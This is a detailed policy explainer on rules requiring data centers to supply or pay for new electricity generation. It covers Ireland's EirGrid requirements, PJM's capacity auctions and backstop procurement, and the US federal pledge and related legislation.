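Suppose a data center has a 100 MW connection and uses 80 percent of it on average. It consumes 100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours, or about 701 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Eighty percent of that is about 561 GWh. If wind farms average 30 percent of their rated output, each megawatt of capacity produces 2,628 MWh a year, so the developer must support about 213 MW of new wind to match the 561 GWh.

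The wind farms also count slightly toward the dispatchable requirement. In EirGrid's example, wind counts for 5.6 percent of its capacity and gas turbines for 86.3 percent. The 213 MW of wind therefore counts as 12 MW, leaving 88 MW for the dispatchable plant, which requires 102 MW of gas turbines (88 ÷ 0.863). In total, the developer has to support about 315 MW of new plant for a 100 MW connection.

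A battery needs a higher rated output than a gas turbine because it can run down before a shortage ends. EirGrid's example does not include a battery, but at PJM's 57 percent rating for four-hour batteries, the site would need 154 MW of batteries, 52 MW more than with gas turbines. If the Irish rating were 30 percent, the site would need about 290 MW.

| New wind | Credit for wind | Gas turbines needed | Four-hour batteries needed at PJM's rating |
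|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 MW | 116 MW | 175 MW |
| 213 MW, all output used | 12 MW | 102 MW | 154 MW |
| 305 MW, 30% of output lost | 17 MW | 96 MW | 145 MW |

The first row matters because the dispatchable plant must be ready on opening day, while the wind farms can follow up to six years later. A developer whose wind farms are not yet running would presumably need the full 116 MW of turbines at the start. The last row allows for times when EirGrid orders wind farms to cut their output, for instance because the power lines are full. Only electricity that the wind farms generate counts toward the 80 percent, so a developer who expects to lose 30 percent of their output to these cuts has to build more.

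### Connections since the decision

The new process is too recent to have produced many connections. The CRU told the network operators to publish their procedures by March 31, 2026, and EirGrid's is dated May 20. EirGrid needs about seven and a half months to make an offer if the associated power plants already have their own connection offers, and up to 18 months if they have just applied. A developer who applied on the first day with everything ready would ordinarily wait until January 2027 for an offer. Neither EirGrid nor the CRU appears to have reported an offer under the new rules.

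The new rules will have little effect on demand for several years, because data centers will keep growing under older contracts. William Fry puts the capacity operating in Dublin in mid-2025 at about 1,150 MW, well below the 2,000 MW that EirGrid has under contract nationally. Applications filed before December 12, 2025, also stay under the 2021 direction. In its first account of the decision, William Fry wrote that it covers existing applications, but EirGrid's policy contradicts this.

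Developers have told EirGrid they are interested in another 6,000 MW, but the grid has room for very little of it. EirGrid considers greater Dublin "fully constrained", partly because of the generators that the rule requires. When a fault occurs on a line, every nearby generator feeds current into it, and circuit breakers must be able to interrupt that current. In Dublin, the current from a fault could already exceed what some of the equipment can handle. EirGrid cannot connect more generators to most of the city's grid until it has built more lines at the highest voltage, and a data center cannot connect without a generator.

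Outside Dublin, EirGrid found room for 50 to 100 MW around each of Galway, Limerick and Cork. The total of 150 to 300 MW is at most 5 percent of developers' expressed interest. Because of work already planned at the substations, EirGrid advises developers to assume that these areas can take new connections only from the mid-2030s. A developer who brings all the required generation can therefore still wait a decade to connect to the transmission grid.

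Developers who build outside Dublin can also have trouble with planning permission. A US company chose Mayo, on the west coast, because of the constraints around Dublin, but lost its permission in September over climate concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

### Gas for the new plants

EirGrid does not expect data centers under the new rules to worsen the shortage of generating capacity, since they must bring their own. But gas-fired plants need a secure fuel supply. The CRU has warned that data center growth will make it hard to find enough gas in extreme cold, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). Its analysis found that 17 planned data centers would need as much gas as six large power plants or 2.6 million homes.

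The December decision added no new conditions for gas connections. Under a separate plan, data centers would get cheaper gas if they accept that the supply may stop at times. The plants that support a data center's connection would need another fuel if those interruptions affected them. Otherwise, the matching capacity could be unavailable on the coldest days, when the grid needs it most. EirGrid asks applicants to explain their fuel arrangements before they apply.

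### The court challenge and the six-year gap

Environmental groups object mainly to the gas that data centers could use before the renewable requirement takes effect. Hannah Daly, a professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork, told a parliamentary committee that fossil fuels would probably supply the extra demand during the first six years, the Irish Examiner reported in *Growth of AI data centres a 'generated arms-race type narrative'*. The 100 MW data center in the example could use about 4,200 GWh in that time without any new renewable supply. Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a think tank, called the 80 percent target a step change in The Irish Times (2026) but conceded that the six-year period could involve significant fossil fuel use.

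The total effect on emissions depends on how many data centers connect. Daly's working paper models the energy use and emissions from 5,800 MW of new data centers, according to University College Cork's *Hannah Daly speaks at Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of developers' interest, and EirGrid's findings suggest that the grid could connect only a small part of that capacity before the mid-2030s.

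Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth have sued the CRU. They argue that the decision breaches Irish and European law and would lock the country into "high-emitting, expensive fossil gas" (ClientEarth, *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision*, 2026). The High Court let the case proceed in April (The Irish Times, *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy*, 2026) and started hearing it in November (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). It does not appear to have ruled yet.

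The dispute is about what Ireland's climate law requires of an energy regulator. Philip Lee explains that the CRU does not think the law expands its functions, so it believes it cannot impose emissions caps through connection policy. It instead based the 80 percent requirement on its duty to take account of renewable energy policy. In court, its lawyers argued that its primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). A Supreme Court ruling earlier in the year may have strengthened the groups' position. Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin politician, told The Journal that the ruling obliges the CRU to align its connection decisions with the country's carbon budgets.

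EirGrid warns that developers who apply before the judgment in the case do so at their own risk, because the court could force changes to the application process. Zara West of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the uncertainty to affect data center development.

The industry's main complaint is delay. The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reported that waits for grid connections were deterring developers, and quoted a lobbyist who said the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problems. A rule change could remove the generation requirement, but Dublin would still be short of transmission lines. The government's plan, published in January 2026, is to steer the largest users toward "green energy parks" close to renewable plants, mostly from 2030 onward.

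## The PJM grid: charging large customers for new plants or cutting them off first

PJM has proposed two measures to make data centers responsible for new supply. It would buy capacity from new plants on long contracts and charge the areas where demand from large customers is growing. It would also cut power during a shortage to new large customers that had brought no capacity of their own before cutting power to other customers. Both measures are weaker than the Irish rule because a developer could still connect without bringing a plant. Neither was in force in early December 2026. FERC suspended the first for five months on September 29 and rejected most of the second in October.

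### How the capacity auction sets a price

PJM bases its capacity requirement on forecast peak demand for a future June-to-May year. It adds a reserve margin, currently 20 percent, intended to limit shortages to one day in ten years, then converts the total to accredited capacity. The requirement for 2028/29 was 156,013 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Some utilities cover their own customers' share outside the auction. For the rest, owners of power plants and batteries, and companies that pay customers to cut their use, offer capacity at a price.

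PJM publishes a demand curve that sets what it will pay at each level of supply. The price rises as supply runs short, and all winning plants receive the same price, so even a small shortage can be expensive.

| Year of delivery | Price per MW-day | PJM's simulated price without the temporary cap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No temporary cap | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No temporary cap | $14.7 billion |
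| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion |

The July 2026 auction cost $16.4 billion (138,318 MW × $325 per MW-day × 365 days). Its price cap grew out of an agreement between PJM and Governor Shapiro, Utility Dive reported. PJM estimates that without the cap, the auction would have cost $29.7 billion and secured only 77 MW more, because it had already bought nearly all the capacity offered. By that estimate, the cap saved customers $13.3 billion. PJM warns, however, that a cap can reduce investment, and its simulation cannot include plants that investors never offered.

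### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM, estimates how much data centers add to the cost of an auction by removing their demand from the forecast, recalculating the auction's cost, and comparing the result with the actual cost. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the July auction. The total attributed to data centers over four auctions is $29.4 billion, the figure cited in Shapiro's executive order and nearly half of the $63.6 billion that those auctions cost.

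News reports express the July result as two different percentages. The $6.3 billion that data centers added is 38 percent of the auction's actual cost. It is also 62 percent of the $10.1 billion that the auction would have cost without them, which is why Carrier Management (2026) reported an increase of "more than 60%".

The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of this came from data centers that companies had not yet built, so customers were paying to reserve capacity for sites that might never open.

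The counterfactual does not establish that data centers were the only cause of the higher price. Owners have retired about 15,000 MW of plants in the region since 2022, and a calculation that kept those plants open would also produce a lower price. Starting with the 2025/26 auction, PJM also changed how it rates plants, which reduced the capacity they could offer. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, argues that several factors interact to raise electricity prices. But it acknowledges that PJM was an exception in the Lawrence Berkeley research, which found little sign that growing demand raised rates elsewhere.

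The $6.3 billion is also not the same as an increase in household bills, because utilities do not pay the auction price for supply from their own plants or long contracts.

### The monitor's case for new generation, and the replies

Bowring says PJM is "continuing to act like it's business as usual". His solution is to take new data centers out of the main auction and make them bring their own supply. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) sets out the terms:

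- A data center signs a 15-year contract with a new plant. Upgrades to old plants and restarted plants do not count.
- The plant must be in the same local part of the grid and must roughly match the data center's demand hour by hour. A solar farm alone would fail this test, but one with batteries could pass.
- A data center without a contract buys capacity in a separate auction, also for 15 years.
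- A data center that does neither accepts curtailment.

The plan covers data centers of 5 MW or more. Its main advantage is that the data center and the plant owner share all the risk. If the data center never opens, the plant owner can seek payment only from the company that signed the contract, and other customers owe nothing. The monitor had earlier argued that such a rule would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, according to the American Public Power Association.

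The monitor has already lost a related case at FERC. It wanted FERC to establish that PJM could turn away large customers it cannot serve reliably. On March 23, 2026, FERC found that PJM must identify shortages but does not have to solve them, RTO Insider reported. FERC ruled that the monitor had not met its burden of proof, but added that the complaint raised "very important issues".

PJM's members preferred a voluntary scheme, which won more than two-thirds of the vote. Utilities, and perhaps data centers, would have asked PJM to buy a specific amount of capacity for them. The board rejected the scheme because it gave too little assurance that anyone would buy enough (Conboy (2026), in *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*). The board did adopt one of the monitor's ideas, which was to exclude new large customers from later auctions if they lacked their own supply.

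PJM also says it has no jurisdiction to charge individual data centers, because states regulate retail service. The monitor would instead put the duty on load-serving entities, the utilities and retail suppliers that buy power for customers. These entities have signed an agreement that FERC supervises, and the monitor cites a 2016 Supreme Court decision that recognized FERC's authority over capacity supply. That argument has looked weaker since October, when FERC found that PJM's curtailment plan, which also worked through utilities, intruded on state authority.

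Another objection to both the monitor's plan and PJM's is that each new intervention could add to investors' uncertainty. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) reports that investors hold back because they don't know how many data centers will arrive and because PJM keeps considering major changes to its market.

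### Buying new plants directly

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states issued a joint statement of principles that called for protecting consumers from the cost of new demand. PJM's board then ordered a one-time emergency purchase of capacity, according to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*. The purchase, known as the reliability backstop procurement, would be separate from the regular auctions. PJM set the initial target at 6,831 MW, the whole shortfall from the July auction.

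The board's July design, PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), accepts new power plants, batteries and customers' commitments to cut their power use. Projects must be ready by June 2032. All contracts end in May 2043, so a plant that opens in June 2028 gets 15 years and one that opens in June 2032 gets 11. PJM would choose the projects that can start earliest, then the cheapest among them.

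Data centers can also contract for new capacity privately, and PJM subtracts that capacity from its target so that nobody buys it twice. If private contracts covered 2,000 MW of the original target, PJM would buy the remaining 4,831 MW. To encourage such contracts, PJM began collecting proposals from buyers and sellers in June and planned to spend six to nine months matching them.

PJM already has many proposals for new plants. In August it accepted 715 projects, totaling 201,500 MW of rated output, into the first round of its reformed connection process, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026). Projects with another 51,000 MW already had connection agreements, but PJM said permits and equipment shortages were stopping or slowing many of them. A long contract helps a developer borrow money but does not shorten the wait for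 permits or equipment, and backstop projects get no priority in the connection process.

### What a contract would cost

Each winning project receives the price it asked for, but the average across all winners cannot exceed $555 per MW-day. One plant could receive $700 if others asked for less. The ceiling comes from the top of PJM's demand curve for 2028/29.

At $555 a day, one megawatt costs about $203,000 a year. For 1,000 MW, that is $203 million a year and $3.0 billion over 15 years. These are accredited megawatts, so a developer of combined-cycle gas plants would have to build about 1,333 MW to sell 1,000 MW. Under the contract, the developer would also keep the revenue from selling the plants' electricity.

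Most of the $555 replaces money that customers would pay for capacity anyway. Under this "contract for differences", the plant sells its capacity in the regular auction, and the backstop pays only the difference between the auction price and the contract price. If the auction price stays at $325, the backstop pays $230 per MW-day.

| Capacity bought at $555 | Full price per year | Full price over 15 years | Yearly charge above a $325 auction price |
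|---|---|---|---|
| 630 MW | $128 million | $1.9 billion | $53 million |
| 1,000 MW | $203 million | $3.0 billion | $84 million |
| 6,831 MW | $1.38 billion | $20.8 billion | $573 million |

If the regular price fell back to its 2024/25 level of $29, the yearly charge for 1,000 MW would rise to $192 million. The charge is therefore highest when the region turns out not to need the plants.

A developer whose project opens late pays a penalty of 20 percent of the contract price, or about $41 million a year for 1,000 MW at the ceiling price. After three years of delay, PJM cancels the contract. The developer pays no penalty if grid work is the only cause of the delay.

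### Who would pay

PJM would charge each utility area according to its share of the growth in large customers' demand. An area with 30 percent of that growth would pay 30 percent of the cost, or $172 million a year for the full 6,831 MW at a regular price of $325. PJM would bill the area's load-serving entities, and the state would decide which customers pay.

This last step determines whether data centers pay. Under the July design, if a utility did not assign the cost to particular customers, PJM would spread it across everyone in the area, including households. PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The monitor objects that other customers would also bear the risk that a data center never arrives. An area's share would stay fixed for the whole term, even if the project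 behind it failed.

FERC shared some of these concerns. On September 29 it accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, and its chair called the situation a "mess", reports Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*. PJM had planned to start taking bids the next day. In May it had moved the purchase up from 2027 because waiting posed "a heightened reliability risk", according to Acharya (2026), in *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*. The suspension pushed the purchase back to 2027.

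The US Department of Energy also intervened. In a filing, it urged continuous tracking of whether each large project opens, shrinks or fails, so that the customers responsible for new plants could bear the cost (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

PJM filed an amended plan on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes three main changes:

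- **Cost shares.** PJM would measure growth from the actual peak in summer 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29, and utilities would have to report only "firm" growth in large customers' demand. The July design compared two forecasts and counted all growth.
- **Collateral.** Load-serving entities would post less security. The July design required $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a supplier responsible for 100 MW. That is about 18 times the supplier's yearly charge at a regular price of $325.
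- **Departures.** A load-serving entity that leaves PJM would keep paying for the rest of the term.

The $555 ceiling and the credit for private contracts remain. If FERC approves, bidding will open on March 1, 2027, and close on March 28. PJM would set the final target on April 28 and publish the results on May 10.

### From 6,831 MW to 630 MW

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the final target might fall to 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That would be a drop of 91 percent in less than four months.

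A small change in the forecast can cause such a large swing, because the shortfall is the difference between two much larger numbers. The region needed 156,013 MW and secured about 149,182 MW. If lower forecasts explain the whole change, utilities cut about 6,600 MW from forecast peak demand, the equivalent of thirteen 500 MW data centers. That is only 4 percent of the region's forecast peak, so PJM would need a forecast error well below 4 percent to know how many plants to buy.

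Forecasts of data center demand are unlikely to be very accurate, partly because a developer may ask several utilities for power but build at only one site. If three utilities each count the same 500 MW project, the forecast includes 1,500 MW of demand for one data center. Local opposition has also stopped some major projects. In late 2025, PJM staff suggested that large customers post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, which would make speculative requests more expensive.

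The amended plan may have changed what utilities report. Previously, a utility that overstated its growth spread much of the cost across the region. Under the new rules, an area pays more, for up to 15 years, if its utility reports more firm growth. This gives utilities a reason to drop doubtful projects, but also to leave out some that will probably open. The lower figure could therefore understate the shortage.

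If PJM bought 6,831 MW when the region needed 630 MW, it would commit about $19 billion more over 15 years at the ceiling price, though later data centers might use the extra capacity. If it bought 630 MW and the data centers missing from the lower forecast opened, the region would be short of power at peak times and would have to wait years for new plants. The July auction price stands either way, although PJM set it using the higher forecast.

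The 630 MW estimate also covers only one year. PJM still forecasts that peak demand will grow by about 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and it attributes about 30,000 MW of that growth to data centers. According to Power Magazine, PJM warns in its five-year strategy that strain on the grid may increase through 2031 even if the AI industry does badly, because developers have already started building so many data centers.

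PJM's proposed remedy is a registry of large customers that would record each site of 50 MW or more, with its location, opening date, expected demand, backup generators and any new capacity the customer has brought. Silverman, Evans and Glatz (2026) argued in a presentation to PJM's members that a single list would make duplicate requests easier to find. The registry would also give states the information they need to bill the right customers.

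### Cutting off large customers first

PJM filed the registry on August 13 as part of its curtailment plan, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service. The plan would have applied to large customers that open after June 1, 2027. They could have connected without bringing capacity, but PJM could have ordered cuts to any demand they had not covered with qualifying new capacity. For example, if a 500 MW data center brought 300 MW of qualifying new capacity, PJM could have cut the other 200 MW.

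In a shortage, PJM would first run all available plants and stop some power sales to neighboring regions. If reserves were still too low, it would cut power to uncovered large customers before calling on customers who are paid in advance to reduce their use in emergencies. PJM would divide the cuts among utility areas in proportion to their uncovered demand, according to the American Public Power Association.

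A power cut could be a small burden for a data center, because it could keep its servers running on backup generators. The data center could also receive compensation of up to half the rate that PJM charges plants for failing in an emergency. A developer with good backup generators might therefore accept the risk of cuts instead of paying for a plant.

A developer who wanted full protection would have to bring capacity that PJM called "new and not repackaged". The plant would generally have to offer that capacity in ten consecutive yearly auctions and accept the price each auction set. Several data centers could share one plant, as long as they did not count the same megawatts twice.

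The plan would also have changed the auction by leaving uncovered new large customers out of the demand PJM buys capacity for, starting in 2029/30, so they could not raise the capacity price for everyone else. The monitor measures this price effect. A customer's demand would have returned to the auction once its new capacity entered.

In October, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Two small pieces survived, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). The decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Shapiro's request that Pennsylvania's utility commission adopt its own cut-off rule therefore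 matters more than it did in August, though the rule would cover only one of PJM's 13 states.

In November, PJM proposed studying connection requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A joint review could make it easier to connect a data center and its new plant at the same time.

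## The US federal pledge and the bills to make it binding

The US government has asked data center companies to bring new power supply, but no federal law appears to require it. The government made the request through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment that President Trump launched in early 2026. Several bills in Congress would turn parts of the pledge into law, though most deal with who pays for new supply rather than whether anyone builds it. On December 3, Trump signed one of them, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which covers data centers' grid costs.

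### The five commitments

Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24. On March 4, seven companies signed it: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* commits them to do five things:

1. Build, bring or buy the new generation and electricity that their new demand requires, and pay its full cost.
2. Pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment that their data centers require.
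3. Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use the electricity.
4. Hire and train local workers.
5. Coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make backup generators available during shortages.

Only the first commitment concerns new generation. The second and third resemble the special tariffs that many states already have for large customers. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* calls the tariffs written for data centers "essentially binding versions" of the pledge.

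On July 23, Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, power providers and data center developers. The Environmental Protection Agency hosted the event and announced that the pledge would now cover 80 percent of the power delivered to US homes and businesses (EPA 2026). That figure describes the reach of the organizations that signed, not the share of data center demand that new plants will supply.

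The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* reports more than 300 participating organizations. Twenty-three governors, all Republicans, have promised to carry out the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". Only four govern states in PJM: Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia.

### What counts as new supply

The pledge requires companies to build, or buy from, "new or otherwise additive power plants", but it defines neither term. "Otherwise additive" must cover something besides a new plant. Upgrading an old plant to raise its output would fit, and so would restarting a closed nuclear reactor. A contract that keeps an old plant from closing is harder to classify, because it adds nothing to today's supply but leaves the grid with more power than if the plant had closed.

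*White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, points out another gap in the pledge. A company's existing contracts with plants under construction could arguably qualify. If they do, the company could meet part of its commitment with power it arranged before signing.

Under the pledge's "build, bring, or buy" wording, a signatory doesn't have to own a power plant or put one on its site. A company can build its own plant or buy power under contract from someone else's. The pledge doesn't explain "bring", which may cover a plant that another company develops at the data center's request.

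The pledge is also unclear about how much power companies should supply. Its introduction calls on them to provide "all of the energy needed for building and operating data centers", but the first commitment covers only their "new energy demands" and sets no date after which demand counts as new. A company that signed a utility contract in 2025 for a data center opening in 2028 could argue that the center's demand isn't new.

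Pennsylvania's standards use similar language, but the state's template agreement adds tests for peak capacity, yearly energy and location. The pledge has no such tests, so a company with a data center in PJM could match its yearly energy use with new solar farms in Texas and add no capacity in PJM.

The pledge also sets no deadline for bringing the new supply online, so a data center could open in 2028 and rely on the existing grid until its new plant started up in 2032. In Ireland, by contrast, a data center cannot draw power until enough matching capacity is running.

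On the day of the signing, Trump issued a proclamation making the pledge national policy. According to EPA, it declares that signatories guarantee their data centers will not raise household electricity costs. But a company could honor all five commitments and still raise the capacity price that everyone in its region pays, and the pledge doesn't require it to refund the increase.

### Enforcement and tracking

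No statute or regulation contains the pledge, so Perkins Coie expects pressure on signatories to be mainly political and reputational. The White House acknowledges that skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, doubted whether anyone could enforce the pledge, since state regulators, electricity buyers and electricity sellers set power prices. It replies that all of these parties have now made commitments, but it lists only governors, technology companies, power providers and data center developers, not the state utility commissions that approve retail rates. More signatures also do not create a penalty for breaking the pledge.

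The White House publishes the names of signatories but no figures for the megawatts they have built, the contracts they have signed or the rates they have negotiated. No other federal agency appears to track compliance. Anyone tracking it would first have to decide which plants count as additive.

The pledge could still have some indirect legal effect. Perkins Coie advises companies that have not signed it to expect regulators to use it as a benchmark when deciding who pays for new infrastructure.

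### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 on September 16, according to *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (Hale, 2026). The committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), allocates costs but does not require new power generation.

The bill would amend a 1978 law that lists standards for state utility regulators to consider. The new standard would apply to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW on one site, if they request or sign a power contract after the bill becomes law. Their rates would have to recover "the full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve them. Utilities would also have to obtain financial security or contributions before starting the work.

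Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion gas plant for a data center and plans to recover the cost in equal payments over 25 years. If the data center closes after five years, $800 million remains unpaid, ignoring interest. Under the standard, the data center's owner would owe that money. Without such a rule, other customers might have to pay it.

States would not have to adopt the standard. Their regulators would have one year to begin considering it and two years to decide whether to adopt it. The bill would also exempt a state from this process if it had already held a proceeding on a comparable standard or its legislature had voted on one, even if the state had rejected it.

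The standard might also miss much of the cost in PJM, because a local utility that owns no power plants has no generation upgrades to charge for, and the bill does not mention capacity auction prices.

The bill had sponsors from both parties, and the committee approved it unanimously. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports that an earlier version covered any customer with a peak demand of 100 MW or more, but the committee limited the bill to data centers. The data center industry opposed the late changes (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). Technology companies have argued that the law should treat them like other large power users.

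Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a shift that states had already begun with their own tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

After the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked an early attempt to pass it in the Senate, arguing that it did not go far enough, and proposed an alternative (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026). On September 30, the bill failed to advance on a 57–43 vote, three short of the 60 it needed. Only four Democrats supported it, according to Boudreaux's *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans* (2026). National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats, with the midterm elections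 approaching, dismissed the bill as little more than political messaging.

### Bills that deal with supply or connections

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has told developers that if there isn't enough power, "you got to bring the energy with you", according to Tiber Creek Group's *Spotlight BYOG* (2026). The bill closest to requiring this is the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It is unrelated to Pennsylvania's GRID standards.

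The GRID Act would require data centers of 20 MW or more either to prove that they do not raise consumers' bills or to move to off-grid power, according to IBS Electronics' *Data center backlash grows* (2026). This is a weak source because it is a component supplier's news page. PJM's capacity auction could make it hard for data centers in that region to prove they do not raise bills. Many data centers might then have to leave the grid, even though a new plant connected to the grid could also help other customers during a shortage.

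Another proposal, the DATA Act, would exempt off-grid power suppliers from federal rules to make it easier for them to operate. The exemption would not override state laws on who may sell electricity, which can be the larger obstacle.

The Power for the People Act, from Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, would reward data centers for bringing supply. Grid operators would create separate queues for data centers and give priority to projects that bring low-carbon power or storage, according to Congress.wiki's *Power for the People Act of 2026* (2026). A data center that brought neither could still connect, but might wait longer. E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* reported that Van Hollen called the Ratepayer Protection Act "a step in the right direction" that left significant gaps.

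Heinrich's own bill, the GRID Savings Act, would put FERC in charge of connecting customers of 150 MW or more, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. Latitude Media notes that the bill covers only transmission costs, while the House bill also covers generation and local distribution. But Heinrich's bill relies on a federal regulator instead of asking 50 states to consider a standard.

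### The law that Congress passed

On September 30, the day the Ratepayer Protection Act failed, Heinrich appeared with another Democratic senator and two Republicans to promote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved it in November. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Trump signed it two days later.

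*Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that the act would make AI companies pay their electric grid costs. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) describes a requirement that data centers pay energy costs. Neither article mentions a requirement to add power generation.

The rest of the act may do more for new supply, because it aims to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. Slow permits are one cause of the delays in PJM. Faster permits could therefore help a developer who wants to add a power plant, but they would not require anyone to add one.

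Democrats were deeply divided over the act, according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). Environmental groups also split. Opponents told Inside Climate News that they feared the act would accelerate the data center boom and lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land.

### FERC's rules for large connections

FERC does not appear to have issued the national rule for large customers that the Energy Department proposed in October 2025. Senators from both parties called FERC's June 2026 orders to regional grid operators a good first step, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. The operators filed proposals in November.

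An earlier FERC order deals more directly with new supply. On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's rules inadequate for power plants that serve a data center at the same connection point, and told PJM to create a faster connection process for new generation. Under the plan PJM filed in February 2026, according to Perkins Coie, PJM would choose up to 10 projects a year for two years, each with at least 250 MW of accredited capacity and support from the state authority that approves power plant sites. Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5,000 MW, almost three-quarters of the shortfall in PJM's July auction.

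This process would help a data center that wants to bring a power plant, but FERC has not required any data center to bring one. It might hesitate to do so, since in October it found that PJM's curtailment plan intruded on state authority.

### When state law blocks a direct purchase

State law may not allow a company to buy electricity from a new plant. In many states, one utility has a franchise, an exclusive right to sell electricity to customers in its territory. National Law Review's *Bring, Buy, or Build?* (2026) explains how this affects data centers.

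Suppose a 500 MW gas plant stands next to a data center and serves it over a private line. If the data center company owns the plant, it is supplying itself, which state laws generally allow. If an independent power company owns the same plant and sells the electricity to the data center, regulators may treat the sale as unauthorized retail service.

Owning the plant avoids this problem, but a plant of that size can cost billions of dollars. Many developers would prefer an independent company to finance, own and run it under a long contract. National Law Review warns that these developers may discover the legal problem late in planning, before they reach questions of permits or fuel.

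A special utility tariff, like the one Google used in Nevada, can avoid conflict with the utility's franchise because the utility itself sells the new plant's power to the data center. But the utility has to cooperate, and it may prefer to build and own the plant itself. Jeff Dennis of the Electricity Customer Alliance has warned that such disagreements could make the pledge hard to carry out. Utilities that signed the pledge did not agree to give up their exclusive rights.

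Some states allow narrow exceptions. South Carolina permits companies to lease renewable equipment to customers without becoming utilities. In 2014, Iowa's highest court allowed a solar developer to sell power from panels on a customer's site. National Law Review doubts that rules for such projects transfer easily to a 500 MW data center. States also disagree about when a supplier serves "the public", which often determines whether it counts as a utility.

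New Hampshire and Utah have created exemptions that let suppliers serve customers off the grid, but a data center supplied this way gives up the grid's support.

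## Tax breaks and faster grid access as rewards: Virginia, Illinois and Alberta

In 2026, Virginia and Illinois considered bills to reward data centers for bringing new power supply, and the Canadian province of Alberta adopted a similar policy. Virginia's bill offered a sales tax exemption, as Pennsylvania does. The Illinois bill offered better access to the grid, as does Alberta's policy. Both US bills failed. Alberta's policy is in force, and the province has so little spare grid capacity that a developer who brings no power may never get a connection.

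### Virginia's sales tax exemption

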